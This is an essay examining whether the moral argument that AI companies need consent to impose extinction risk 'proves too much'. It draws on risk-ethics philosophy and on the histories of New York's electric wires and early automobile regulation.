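# Does requiring consent to AI risk prove too much?

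## The consent argument about AI and the charge against it

The consent argument about artificial intelligence is a moral objection to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Its proponents hold that advanced AI has some chance of killing every human being, and that nobody may take such a chance with other people's lives without their consent. One reply is that the argument proves too much, meaning that its premises, applied consistently, also lead to conclusions almost everyone rejects. Electricity, automobiles, vaccines, fossil fuels and nuclear deterrence have all put people at risk of death without their consent. Each involves risk imposition, the philosophical term for raising another person's chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. If AI companies act wrongly by imposing risk without consent, power companies and drivers seem to act wrongly too.

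The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, illustrates the argument with a taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with two close relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was deciding at the time whether to release GPT-5, which the company did that same month.

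Häggström sees three differences between the two men. The driver knows the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. The stakes are vastly higher in Altman's case, with a great deal of good to gain and eight billion lives to lose. Finally, the driver asked for permission and Altman did not. Häggström thinks these differences make Altman's duty of restraint heavier than the driver's. The lack of permission clearly supports this conclusion, but the higher stakes support it less clearly, because a larger potential benefit also counts in favour of taking the risk.

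The taxi example also makes requiring consent look less burdensome than it usually is. Everyone in the car can be asked, and a refusal delays them by five minutes. Among eight billion people, someone will always refuse, and a refusal may burden the others much more than a short delay would.

Tristan Harris, a campaigner on the social effects of technology, has made the complaint more bluntly. In February 2026, Steven Boykey Sidley's *Crossed Wires* column in the South African news site Daily Maverick quoted him as saying that about six people are determining the future of eight billion without their consent. Harris added that the heads of the top AI laboratories privately see an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance that all humanity dies, and are willing to take the bet. He named no executive, so the figures are hearsay, but his complaint would hold even if the risk were much lower. *The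 Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an article on the left-wing news site Truthdig, extends the complaint to the chatbots already in use, on the grounds that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted them or the low-grade text and pollution that came with them. This wider version is easier to attack, because hardly any product would pass if its maker needed the public's permission for every nuisance.

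### The argument and the charge, step by step

Written out, the consent argument runs as follows.

1. Nobody may expose other people to a risk of death unless they consent to it.
2. Companies that develop advanced AI expose every living person to a risk of death, because the systems they are trying to build might kill everyone.
3. Most living people have not consented to that risk.
4. Therefore these companies may not go on developing advanced AI.

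Step 2 is a factual claim that many people dispute. Häggström sketches the reasons for believing it and then takes it as his starting point. The charge of proving too much also assumes it, at least for the sake of argument.

Some people deny step 3 because they think the public has consented by using the products. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had 100 million active users two months after its launch. Sigal Samuel, a reporter at Vox, argued in 2024 that using the products does not amount to consent. She said that most users know little about the systems' downsides, and that many adopt a technology because they fear being at a disadvantage at work without it. She added that a parent who has a chatbot write a grocery list has not agreed to the building of a machine that surpasses humans in general ability. The last point is her strongest, and an extinction would also kill people who have never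 used a chatbot.

The charge is aimed at step 1.

5. Power companies, drivers, vaccination authorities, people who burn fossil fuels and governments with nuclear weapons have also exposed others to a risk of death without their consent.
6. If step 1 is true, all of them acted impermissibly.
7. Almost nobody believes that all of them did.
8. Therefore step 1 is false, and the conclusion about AI loses its support.

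This argument is a *reductio ad absurdum*, in which one assumes the opponent's premise, derives something absurd from it, and rejects the premise. It needs only one good example. Many people think nuclear deterrence is wrong, and if they are right, it can't serve as an example, but the example of the family car is still enough to make the charge succeed.

Rejecting step 1 removes only one reason for thinking that AI development is wrong, and others may remain. Häggström's own verdict against the companies rests mostly on the size of the risk and their failure to give any meaningful guarantee of safety, and he discusses consent in only two paragraphs.

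The charge comes from the ethics of risk, the branch of moral philosophy about when people may endanger one another. Since the 1970s, writers in that field have made it against appeals to rights and consent in general, thinking of risks such as those from cars and coal fires.

Someone who wants to keep the conclusion about AI can respond in three ways. The first is to weaken the test so that ordinary technology passes it, but then AI may pass too. The second is to show a relevant difference between AI and other technology and write it into step 1. The defender must then explain why that difference should matter to someone who is about to be killed. The third is to accept the verdict on older technology and say that the people who put cars on the streets wronged the pedestrians who had no say. That may well be true of a particular technology in a particular decade, but accepting the verdict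 as a general policy leads to the problem of paralysis, described below.

### Three tests of consent

Much of the dispute turns on the word "consent" in step 1, which can stand for at least three different tests.

The strictest consent rule is the individual veto, under which a risk is permissible only if every person exposed to it agrees. Medicine comes close to this. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement, and the patient may refuse for a bad reason or for none. The rule is workable there largely because of scale. Asveld (2006) points out in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice* that a medical decision, unlike one about technology, typically concerns a single patient. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* gives the example of a factory that society needs and whose emissions may disturb the people living nearby. Under a veto, a few neighbours could stop it, to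 the detriment of everyone else. For AI, one refusal among eight billion people would be enough to block a system, and infants cannot agree to anything. No developer could ever pass, even one whose system carried a risk of one in a trillion.

Hypothetical consent does away with the actual asking. Whoever applies this test asks whether the exposed people would agree if they were informed and reasonable. Most people would presumably agree to a world with electric light in it, deaths by electrocution included, so the test looks well suited to everyday technology. (Contractualist philosophers have worked out more exact versions.)

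In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) doubts that hypothetical consent can deliver an answer where people disagree about risk itself. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society from an ideal starting position. Hansson says the debate over that book found no single rule for deciding under risk that all the imagined choosers would have to follow. If one simply assumes that they all follow the same rule, the answer comes from that rule and not from their consent.

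Harris's bet offers an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance of extinction. Somebody who weighs outcomes by their probabilities may accept it if they value utopia highly enough. Somebody who guards against the worst outcome will refuse it, and would probably refuse even a 1% chance of extinction. Both may be well informed, and it is hard to show that either is unreasonable. A defender of AI and a critic can therefore both claim humanity's hypothetical consent for their position.

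The third test is collective consent, in which a vote or an accountable public body gives authorisation that binds even those who disagree. *AGI and Democracy* (2024), an Ash Center essay from a workshop series on democracy, calls for "A Democratic Greenlight, Not Just Guardrails" before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. The essay starts from the principle that in a democracy the people are sovereign and should govern together as equals. Sidley also wants a public vote, but admits he has no idea what the ballot question would be.

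Collective consent is much easier to obtain than unanimous consent, and ordinary technologies often have some of it, since legislatures pass road traffic acts and license power stations. For a risk to all of humanity, however, it is unclear who the electorate should be. A vote in the United States might authorise an American company to endanger Americans, but it is not obvious how that vote could give consent on behalf of people in Kenya.

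### The problem of paralysis

The trouble with the individual veto is part of a wider problem about rights, which the American libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick raised in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In a passage that Joshua Rabinowitz quotes in his 1977 article *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, Nozick pictures a line around each person in moral space. He asks whether other people are forbidden to cross the line, or may cross it if they compensate the person inside. Risk makes the question harder, because most acts only might cross the line. Nozick therefore also asked how low the probability of a rights-violating harm must be before imposing that risk no longer violates rights.

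People have a right not to be killed by others. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, considers a case in which A plays Russian roulette on B, who is asleep, and the chamber turns out to be empty. B is neither hurt nor frightened, but A has still violated B's rights. The natural explanation is that B has a right not to be put at risk of being killed, as well as a right not to be killed. David McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, calls the claim that everyone has a right against risk the Risk Thesis.

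A project page at Stockholm University attributes two further assumptions to Nozick: rights are absolute, so nobody may ever infringe them, and a right against the risk of a harm is as strong as the right against the harm itself. In another of Smith's examples, A puts a slice of bread in his toaster, with a chance at most on the order of one in billions of starting a fire in which B dies. Under these assumptions, A has infringed B's right, so he may not make toast. He may not drive past B's house either. Almost everything people do carries some such risk for somebody, so a right against all unconsented risk would forbid almost every ordinary activity.

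Asking for permission does not help much. Hansson points out that a rule of actual consent would let any resident veto anyone who wants to drive in the town, and let the driver veto the resident's coal fire, because its smoke endangers the driver's health. Everyone could block everyone else, which Hansson calls "a society of stalemates".

In 2016 the philosopher Holm examined two escape routes for people who want to keep a right against risk.

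One response is to set a threshold, so that people have a right only against high risks and A could go on making toast. Nozick had already found this unconvincing. In a tradition where stealing a pin violates the owner's rights, there is no minimum size for a harm, and so no obvious basis for setting a minimum probability. Hansson adds that any figure has to come from outside the theory of rights. He reports that the most common proposals for fatal risks are one in 100,000 and one in a million, but describes these as levels that people accept, which may not be acceptable.

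Suppose, as Smith does, that the risk threshold is one in 500,000. A picks a six-chamber revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which has a bullet in it, and is about to fire it at B. The risk to B is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but it would still be right to stop A by force.

In an example McCarthy adapts from McKerlie's *Rights and Risk* (1986), Smith wants to get rid of a noxious chemical cheaply. If he tips it into a pond, his neighbour bears a one in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into the river, a million people each bear a one in a million risk. If a risk violates a person's right only when it exceeds a threshold between those two figures, Smith violates a right by using the pond but not by using the river. Yet the expected number of deaths is 0.00001 from the pond and one from the river, and if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one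 person downstream dies is about 63%. A threshold applied to each person's risk therefore lets a polluter make a risk permissible by spreading it over enough people.

This matters for AI because a risk can be small for each person and appalling in total. A one in a million chance of killing everyone looks negligible to any one person, but Häggström calculates that it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. A critic of AI still needs a threshold even if the veto covers only risks of global catastrophe. Häggström notes that whenever he crosses a street, there is some chance that he starts a chain of events ending in such a catastrophe, as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to a world war. He guesses that the chance exceeds 10⁻³⁰, a risk so small that he would not object to a taxi driver taking it with his life. A veto without a threshold would still forbid him to cross the street.

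The other way out is to deny that rights are absolute. McCarthy gives the example of a person who suddenly falls ill and takes a small amount of a life-saving drug from the plentiful stock of someone away on holiday. The taker infringes the owner's right but acts permissibly, and owes compensation afterwards. McCarthy borrows from Judith Jarvis Thomson the view that an infringement is permissible if the good it brings sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a 10% chance of a ten-unit harm and a 1% chance of a hundred-unit harm each weigh as much as a certain harm of one unit. Very little good is enough to justify the small risk of a drive in the country. Justifying speeding takes something like a critically injured passenger on the way to hospital. In normal circumstances, no amount of good justifies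 exposing a person to high levels of radiation.

Smith finds this jarring, because if a wish for toast can outweigh a neighbour's right, the right cannot be worth much. Other writers have called this the cheapening of rights. McCarthy replies that people probably already take small risks to large numbers of people too lightly, and that trivial infringements seem absurd only to those who still half believe that rights are absolute.

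Holm objects that if every imposition of risk infringes a right, and every infringement creates a duty to compensate, then a driver owes something to everyone he passes, including the thousands he never touches. He concluded that McCarthy's scheme brings the paralysis back through the duty to compensate, and that the problem looks fatal to a right against risk unless somebody can say where the morally relevant threshold lies. He also notes that nobody can compensate the dead. After a road death, the driver can at least pay the victim's family, but after an extinction nobody would be left to make or receive a payment.

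McCarthy's theory is useful for assessing the consent argument even if Holm is right about the payments. On this theory, a risk is normally permissible if the exposed person agrees *or* if the good sufficiently outweighs the burden. Step 1 then becomes the claim that nobody may expose others to a risk of death without their consent unless enough good comes of it. Drivers meet this condition. Whether AI companies do depends on how large the risk is and how much good they can expect to do, so it is no longer enough for a critic to point out that nobody was asked. McCarthy also thinks that a person who imposes a justified risk should still *seek* consent, unless doing so would be unduly burdensome. He names two common obstacles: one often cannot tell who will bear the risk, and there are too many people to ask. A developer of dangerous AI cannot cite the first, since the risk falls on everybody.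 The developer has an unusually strong claim to the second, but it hardly excuses asking nobody.

Few philosophers are comfortable with dropping consent altogether and counting only total costs and benefits. One of Hansson's examples shows why. Gas is leaking in the machine room of a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion after he finishes the work, or they can release the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a one-in-a-thousand risk of death. The expected deaths are 0.9 if they send him and 10 if they release the gas, so if only totals count, they should send him. Hansson thinks a rational person may refuse to do so. People appeal to consent because they want some protection against this kind of reasoning, and they still want it after learning that the veto is unworkable.

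### Häggström's retreat to collective consent

Häggström concedes most of the charge. He writes that, at first glance, it seems immoral of Altman to risk Häggström's life without his informed consent. But he argues that if every person had a veto, the technological progress that has created so much wealth would stop. He also takes up Hansson's point in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) that anything short of a veto does not deserve the name of informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström concludes that the medical idea of informed consent does not suit engineering projects that affect a whole society.

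He still thinks the companies need "democratically legitimate collective consent from the population at large". To get it, he argues, a country would have to hold elections in which AI risk was central to the campaign and voters understood it. He wrote in August 2025 that none of this existed. His reason goes beyond the risk of extinction. Even if the companies succeed, he expects them to wreak havoc in the labour market and transform every part of society, and he thinks doing that without a clear mandate is an injustice against everyone.

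This retreat is sensible, but if Hansson is right about the word, Häggström is now demanding political authorisation, and the outvoted will bear the risk without having agreed to it, much as people who aren't asked do today. His argument from social upheaval also revives the original charge, because cars and electricity transformed every part of society too, and no country held the kind of election he describes beforehand.

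Defenders of the AI companies sometimes present this history as a good thing, arguing that the public is too unimaginative to judge an invention in advance. They cite a remark often (and doubtfully) attributed to Henry Ford, that his customers would have asked for faster horses. The printing press, the telegraph and electricity arrived because a few people decided on them. In the same 2024 article, Samuel replied that society has often let inventors decide, but this does not show that it was always right to do so, and that consulting large numbers of people was hard before mass communication. The older inventions did real harm, but none threatened to wipe out humanity or subject it to another species. For the few technologies that did pose a threat on that scale, governments have tried to set up global oversight, as with the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention.

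Her point about mass communication excuses the pioneers of the telegraph but does little to excuse anyone later. A government could hold a referendum on private cars next year, and hardly anyone thinks that motorists do wrong by driving in the meantime. Her reply therefore depends mainly on her claim about extinction, with which she tries to show a relevant difference. If that claim holds, step 1 should forbid only risks to humanity as a whole, and so would not apply to the driver or the power company. The claim still needs an argument, because a pedestrian killed by a car loses his life just as he would in a global catastrophe, and he was not asked for his consent either.

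Samuel does not expect the public to settle technical details. She would ask it broad questions, such as whether a government should enforce safety standards before a catastrophe or only punish companies afterwards, and whether some kinds of AI should not exist. This partly answers Sidley's objection about what would be on the ballot. The two treaties she cites are a less direct precedent, since governments negotiated them and no worldwide electorate voted on either.

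## Electricity in homes and streets

Electricity arrived in New York because a few companies decided to sell it. But they needed the city's permission to string wires over its streets, and within ten years the city was withdrawing some of that permission.

According to the NYC Municipal Archives' *The Electric Grid*, the Brush Electric Company lit Madison Square Park and Broadway in 1880 with arc lamps, each bright enough to replace four or five gas lamps. Two years later Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station, which sent low-voltage current through underground cables to bulbs inside buildings. The arc-light companies hung their wires on poles because that cost much less than digging trenches. By 1886 the city had over 1,500 arc lamps, according to a history by the City University of New York.

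The overhead wires ran at much higher voltages than Edison's cables, and Edison explained why in *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* (1889). A company usually put forty lamps on one circuit. Each lamp needed 50 volts, so the circuit needed 2,000. Four circuits of ten lamps would have needed only 500 volts each, but about two and a half times as much copper. Edison was selling the rival system and wanted a legal limit on voltage, but his arithmetic is right. The lighting wires hung among telegraph, telephone, police and fire department wires, and a telegraph wire that touched one of them could also kill.

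In 1884 the state legislature gave companies in large cities until November 1885 to bury their wires. That proved impossible, and later laws created a Board of Electrical Control to oversee construction of underground conduits. Once the conduits in a street were ready, the board could give the owners of overhead wires there 90 days to take them down. The companies resisted. In the months after a blizzard brought down poles and wires all over the city in March 1888, Brush threatened to leave New York if it had to bury its lines. A federal court upheld the burial laws in April 1889, in *Western Union Tel. Co. v. Mayor of the City of New York*.

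### The death of John Feeks

On 8 October 1889 a live wire killed the lineman Charles Erdmann. Three days later John Feeks, who worked on telegraph lines for Western Union, touched a charged wire above the corner of Chambers and Centre Streets. According to CUNY's account, thousands of people watched his body hang there for more than an hour, with flames coming from his mouth and nostrils. Nobody ever established whose current had killed him. One contemporary list dates his death to 12 October, but in a letter to Edison that the archive dates to the 11th, the journalist Joseph Clarke wrote that he had seen it that day.

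The Board of Electrical Control had already resolved on 9 October that the companies must stop using overhead lighting wires until its expert certified them as safe. Mayor Hugh Grant had said he would rather see every electric light in the city stop than be responsible for a death. On 12 October he ordered the commissioner of public works, Thomas Gilroy, to take down all badly insulated lighting wires. The arc lamps went dark three days after Feeks died, according to HNN, a history news site.

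Three lighting companies went to court, complaining that Gilroy's men were cutting down good wires along with bad ones and that the board had refused to let the companies make repairs. A judge issued an injunction requiring Gilroy to list each defect in writing and allow a reasonable time for repair before removing anything.

The appeal court reversed this before the end of the year. The presiding judge, Van Brunt, wrote in *United States Illuminating Co. v. Grant*, "Human life is more sacred than the forms of legal procedure." He said that if the board had wrongly refused repair permits, the companies could have asked a court to compel it to issue them, but they had not tried. He called their conduct gross negligence. In his view, any citizen could take down a wire that threatened to kill people in a public street, and the commissioner certainly could.

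Gilroy's men then cut down miles of wire. Over the next few years the poles came down as the city finished its conduits. *Wired Cityscapes in New York City*, on the website Geographic Guide, dates the removal of Manhattan's last overhead wires to 1904.

### Buyers, workers and passers-by

The charge lumps together everyone whom electricity put at risk, but they stood in quite different positions.

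A householder or shopkeeper who paid for an electricity connection agreed to the risk about as clearly as anyone agrees to the risks of a purchase. If the buyer had a fair idea of the danger, the supply passes even the individual veto for that person, the test that requires everyone exposed to agree. But the buyer's agreement does not cover their children, servants or tenants, and certainly not their neighbours.

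Workers took the risk for pay. They could sometimes refuse a job, and during the blizzard the companies' linemen refused to climb the poles. How far a wage shows consent depends on what the worker knew and what other work he could get. A lineman for a lighting company at least knew what his employer's wires carried. Feeks worked for a telegraph company, and the current that killed him most likely came from a lighting company with which he had no contract. He had agreed to work at a height among wires, but to the lighting company he was almost a passer-by.

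Passers-by had not agreed to the risk from electric wires. In a letter to Edison of 22 October 1889, Harold Brown, who was campaigning against alternating current, listed eighteen people killed by lighting currents, nearly all of them since July. At least ten, including Feeks and Erdmann, worked for electric, telegraph or telephone companies. Two clerks and a fruit dealer died on the sidewalk in Columbus, Houston and Pueblo. A wire dangling over a streetcar line killed a child in Wichita. Another fruit dealer, Giuseppe Mazza, died in New York. The danger continued after the October order. The Ann Arbor Register's *The Deadly Wires* reported in November that a telephone wire had fallen across the Fourth Avenue car track while touching a lighting circuit. The wire killed a horse and severely shocked the driver and a police sergeant.

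This group matters most to the comparison with AI because someone who walks under a wire, like someone who has never used a chatbot, has not bought or signed anything. The walker could in principle take another street, but in lower Manhattan in 1889 that street usually had wires too.

### How many people died

The contemporary counts are rough. Edison wrote of nearly a hundred recorded deaths, most of them among employees. Brown counted 10 deaths in the United States in 1886, 19 in 1887 and 42 in 1888, and thought he had found little more than half of the true total. In February 1890, the Auckland Star's *Deaths from Electricity* reprinted a New York correspondent's report, which gave 116 officially reported deaths in the United States since 1880, including 25 in New York City within two years. The same article quoted the trade journal *The Electrician*, which suspected interested parties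 of exaggerating the toll. Brown and Edison both wanted to discredit alternating current, so their counts warrant the same suspicion.

Some people also doubted the danger of electricity before Feeks died. In an 1888 talk reproduced on the website Todayinsci, a speaker put the number of electrical deaths in one city at five in ten years and said they had made the news because they were so rare. He had seen six cases of death or severe injury from horse-cars in the previous three weeks.

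New York had about 1.5 million inhabitants, so 25 deaths in two years means a yearly risk of roughly one in 120,000 per person. That is slightly below one in 100,000, the higher of the two common thresholds that Hansson reports. A lineman's risk was far higher than this average, and a pedestrian's was lower.

Accidental contact with electric current, excluding lightning, now kills a few hundred people a year in the United States, a large share of them at work. With 300 deaths in a population of about 340 million, the yearly risk is a little under one in a million. The 42 deaths Brown counted in 1888, among some 60 million Americans, come to 0.7 per million, or somewhat more than one if he missed nearly half. The two national rates are close even though most Americans in 1888 lived nowhere near a lighting wire and practically every building now has one.

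Electricity also replaced fuels that killed people. Immigrant families in New York's tenements lit their rooms with kerosene lamps and cooked on small kerosene stoves, often next to straw mattresses. According to the Jewish Book Council, fires from kerosene lamps were still so common well into the twentieth century that some arsonists left a broken lamp behind to make their fires look accidental. Gas could suffocate people as well as burn them. A newspaper list headed *Tragic Deaths* recorded 372 accidental asphyxiations in New York in 1913, when the city had about five million people. That is about one death per 13,000 people, or about nine times the city's electrocution rate at the height of the alarm over the wires.

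The comparison is loose. The list gives no cause for the asphyxiations, although household gas contained carbon monoxide and probably caused most of them. By 1913 many New Yorkers had electric light but still cooked with gas, so some of these deaths came from a use of gas that electricity had not yet replaced. House fires started by electrical faults also kill several hundred Americans in a typical year. Even so, replacing gas and kerosene lighting with electricity very likely saved lives overall.

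That is a strong reason to think electricity was worth having, but it doesn't show that Mazza consented to the risk. The people whom electricity saved from lamp fires were mostly not the people whom falling wires killed, and in the 1880s many who walked under the wires had no electric light at home. Today, nearly everyone endangered by the electricity supply also uses it.

### What the city had permitted

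New York's lighting companies had public permission to put up poles and wires. State law required "the consent of the municipal authorities", which the common council gave by resolution. The city was also a customer, and in 1885 it set aside $716,700 for lighting its streets, parks and public places. An account in which a handful of inventors simply imposed electricity on the public is therefore incomplete.

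This was patchy as collective consent, meaning authorisation that binds even those who disagree. Women could not vote for the mayor or the aldermen. An anonymous writer, in a memo in Mayor Grant's files, accused the board of "practically giving away" the franchises and complained that it met in a building one of its commissioners owned. In *West Side Electric Co v Consolidated Telegraph Electrical Subway Co*, the parties disagreed about which city body had the power to give the consent the law required.

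It was also unclear what the city had consented to. Judge Barrett, who agreed with Van Brunt but wrote separately, noted that the companies had organised under an 1848 law, passed when probably nobody had imagined lighting streets this way. He thought the companies had acquired property rights by spending large sums in reliance on the city's permission, and could not lose those rights without compensation. But neither the legislature nor the city had authorised bare wires that could kill a pedestrian. Permission to run a lighting business therefore did not include permission to run it dangerously, and a company had no permission for a wire once it became dangerous.

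Van Brunt went further. If a lighting company could not operate without endangering passers-by, even with every care, he doubted that the legislature itself could authorise it unless the street was closed to the public and those who lost by the closure were compensated. His reason was partly the technical one that streets existed for people to travel on. But he was also suggesting that collective consent has a limit, because some dangers are too great for a legislature to impose on people who are only walking past. A third judge, Brady, wanted uninterrupted protection for as long as the current flowed. He admitted that this might seem harsh, and no electrical system has ever achieved it.

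The law later settled on a more workable approach, which Britain had already begun to adopt in its Electric Lighting Act of 1882. The act, which Edison held up as an example to New York, let the Board of Trade, a government department, add safety regulations to a company's licence after granting it. In the United States, insurers, engineers and others drew up the first National Electrical Code in 1897, and states and cities have since written versions of it into law. Such a code gives nobody a veto, but it is a fairly good case of collective consent when an elected body adopts it and can tighten it after an accident.

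Hypothetical consent depends on what informed and reasonable people would agree to. A passer-by in 1889 might well have accepted the small risk of electric lighting in exchange for safer streets at night and fewer lamp fires at home. It is hard to see why the same person would have accepted worn insulation overhead when the companies could have repaired it. The companies kept their lines on poles to save money, and Edison said they used high voltages for the same reason. Hypothetical consent therefore covers electricity, but not the way New York's companies supplied it in 1889.

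Electricity is a less clear example than the charge of proving too much needs, because three appeal judges and much of the public thought New York's lighting companies had acted impermissibly in 1889. But the judges objected to the companies' negligence, and would have let them continue with safe wires without requiring each pedestrian's consent.

A defender of the charge that requiring consent proves too much can use a modern, well-run utility as the example instead. The utility exposes everyone near its lines to a very small risk without having asked each of them, and hardly anyone thinks this is wrong. A consent test that gives each individual a veto would let one resident shut the utility down, so the charge succeeds against that test.

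Electricity is a much weaker counterexample to a demand for collective consent. New York gave permission late and piecemeal, but officials could revoke it for one wire or one street and leave the rest of the system running. They did so after a few dozen deaths, and some of the city's lamps went dark for a while.

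## Automobiles and the people outside them

Drivers run a risk and get the use of a car in return, while the pedestrians they pass also run a risk and may get nothing. People who walked under New York's lighting wires were in much the same position, but cars have killed far more passers-by than the wires did.

### Britain between two speed limits

The Australian economist John Quiggin recounted the history of Britain's roads on the group blog Crooked Timber, in reply to Marc Andreessen, a technology investor and Meta board member. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) claims that people will die if AI is slowed down. In interviews he has compared resistance to AI with Britain's red flag laws, which required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of a motor vehicle. The comparison implies that timid legislators held back a useful machine.

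Quiggin points out that Parliament passed the laws because of steam traction engines, not cars. These engines might frighten horses as they travelled between farms. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878, some years before Karl Benz built his first petrol car, so the flag never slowed one. It repealed the remaining rules in 1896, when England had at most a few dozen cars. Those rules may have put off a few early buyers, which gives Andreessen's comparison slightly more support than Quiggin allows.

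A limit of 14 mph replaced the old laws, and Parliament soon raised it to 20. As car ownership spread through the upper class, drivers largely ignored the limit, and Britain abolished it in 1931. In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70% of them pedestrians and cyclists, although barely 10% of households owned a car. Quiggin calls this "literal class warfare". Britain had about 46 million people, so the yearly risk of being killed by a car while walking or cycling was about one in 9,000. That is eleven times the higher threshold Hansson reports, one in 100,000.

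In 1935 the government set a new limit of 30 mph in built-up areas, and this time the police enforced it. They used unmarked cars and issued more than 75,000 speeding fines in the first calendar year. Road deaths fell by over 10% in the first year, though the speed limit may not explain the whole fall, because driving tests and marked pedestrian crossings arrived at about the same time. By 2025 provisional road deaths in Great Britain were down to 1,556, according to Highways News' *British road casualty numbers show ‘precious little progress’*, and Quiggin estimates that deaths per kilometre travelled have fallen by around 99%.

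Quiggin calls cars essential to modern life and does not think Britain should have banned them. He expects some form of AI to become essential too, and wants governments to reduce the dangers while keeping most of the benefits. He would give special attention to people harmed by a technology they did not choose, which gives them a stronger voice in regulation but no veto.

The history of Britain's speed limit is also a warning about collective consent. An elected Parliament abolished the limit only a few years after British women had won the vote on the same terms as men. The decision had about as much democratic authorisation as most laws do, but that did little for people on foot in the deadly years that followed. Parliament was able to correct the mistake within about four years because it had killed only a small part of the population.

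### The Cincinnati ballot

American pedestrians began with a stronger claim to the street. *Fighting Traffic* (Norton, 2008) describes the first cars in American cities as intruders in a place that belonged mainly to walkers, horse-drawn vehicles and streetcars. Children played in the roadway, and courts mostly sided with pedestrians. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* cites a New York traffic judge who explained in 1923 that driving is a privilege, which the state may limit or withdraw.

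Motor vehicles killed 17,000 to 18,000 Americans that year. Norton says in *The Modern Moloch*, a 99% Invisible radio programme, that three-quarters of them were pedestrians. According to the programme, half of the pedestrians who died in cities were under 16. Its title comes from a newspaper cartoon of a driver kneeling before a car and offering it a bowl of dead children, as worshippers of the ancient god Moloch were said to do.

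Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks* describes a compromise the city had tried in 1917. Cars had to keep to 8 mph in the business district and 15 mph in residential districts, and pedestrians had to keep to sidewalks and crosswalks. Police arrested a schoolteacher for crossing the street wrongly after she got off a streetcar, but motorists generally ignored the speed limits.

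In June 1922 a citizens' committee announced a petition for a stricter rule that would require every car in the city to have a governor, a mechanical device that limited its speed to 25 mph. The police would seal each governor, and tampering with it would be an offence. The proposal went to the voters in November 1923, a rare case of the public deciding directly how much risk a new technology could impose.

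A lawyer named Eli Frankenstein chaired the committee, whose other members included two railroad men and a letter carrier. Its only donor was Walter Pentlarge, a manufacturer who had hit a four-year-old boy while driving in 1915, and who gave $1,392.66. Opponents raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors, including some large corporations, and had the support of the Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council. They warned in full-page advertisements that the ordinance would build a wall around the city, since visitors' cars would need governors too. They also pointed out that a driver could shift into neutral and coast downhill at any speed.

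The measure lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012, with 87% of voters against it. Norton says the petitions carried about 40,000 signatures, although he can't vouch that every signer was real. If most were, many signers must have voted no or stayed at home. The opponents' five-to-one advantage in money probably helped them. But doctors, trade unionists and businessmen all opposed the measure, so it is hard to dismiss the result as something the car dealers bought.

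Norton writes that the takeover of American streets by cars was not "the choice of a democratic majority". The Cincinnati vote weighs against that claim but doesn't refute it, because voters rejected one clumsy device and nobody asked them whether pedestrians should give up the roadway. Children, who made up a large share of the people cars were killing, could not vote. Collective consent is supposed to bind people who were outvoted, but it is less clear why it should bind people who were too young to vote. Cincinnati recorded 103 automobile deaths in the year of the vote and 201 in 1934.

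The ballot still frightened the car trade. Auto clubs, dealers and manufacturers, who had begun to call themselves "motordom", set out to show that pedestrians could be reckless too. They took up the word "jaywalker" ("jay" was slang for a country bumpkin) and had boy scouts hand out cards explaining it. The head of the Los Angeles automobile club helped get an ordinance against jaywalking passed in 1924, then asked the police to ridicule offenders in public instead of arresting them. By 1930, according to Norton, most street users agreed that streets were chiefly for motor traffic, although most city families still had no car.

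This history weakens one premise of the charge of proving too much, that ordinary drivers do nothing wrong. Almost everyone now accepts that premise, but many Americans in 1923 did not, and companies selling cars worked hard to change their minds. A critic of AI can fairly say that people's later acceptance of a technology is poor evidence that its makers had the right to impose it. Still, advertising can persuade people of something true. Most people who campaign against cars today want slower traffic and safer crossings, and few of them think that a careful driver wrongs everyone he passes.

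### Calabresi's deity

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi used to test his students' acceptance of cars with a thought experiment. Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* (2010) reproduces his account of it from *Ideals, Beliefs, Attitudes, and the Law* (1985). An evil deity appears to the president, or to whoever controls the legal system, and offers a gift that would make life more pleasant. The gift can be anything that does not save lives. In exchange, the deity will pick a thousand young men and women at random each year to die horribly. Nearly all the students refused. Calabresi then asked how the gift differed from the automobile, which took some 55,000 lives a year.

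The question is meant to show that people accept a trade when it comes with a familiar technology but would reject the same trade if somebody stated it openly. They dislike putting a price on lives. A Cato Institute review of a later book by Calabresi similarly notes that people may cringe when they learn that the planners of a construction project counted the expected deaths as one more expense.

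Cars might be distinguished from the deity's offer in several ways. Cars also save lives, such as by carrying the sick to hospital. Calabresi's first condition rules out that reply, but he later dropped the condition. Drivers can lower their own risk by taking care, whereas the deity's victims can do nothing, but this does little to help a child on the sidewalk. It also seems important that the deity kills people deliberately and a driver doesn't. But the students had to answer as the president, who would foresee the deaths and accept them without intending them, much as a legislature does when it opens the roads to cars. Perhaps the biggest difference is how the choice arises, since no country was ever offered the car as a single bargain with the full number of deaths stated in advance.

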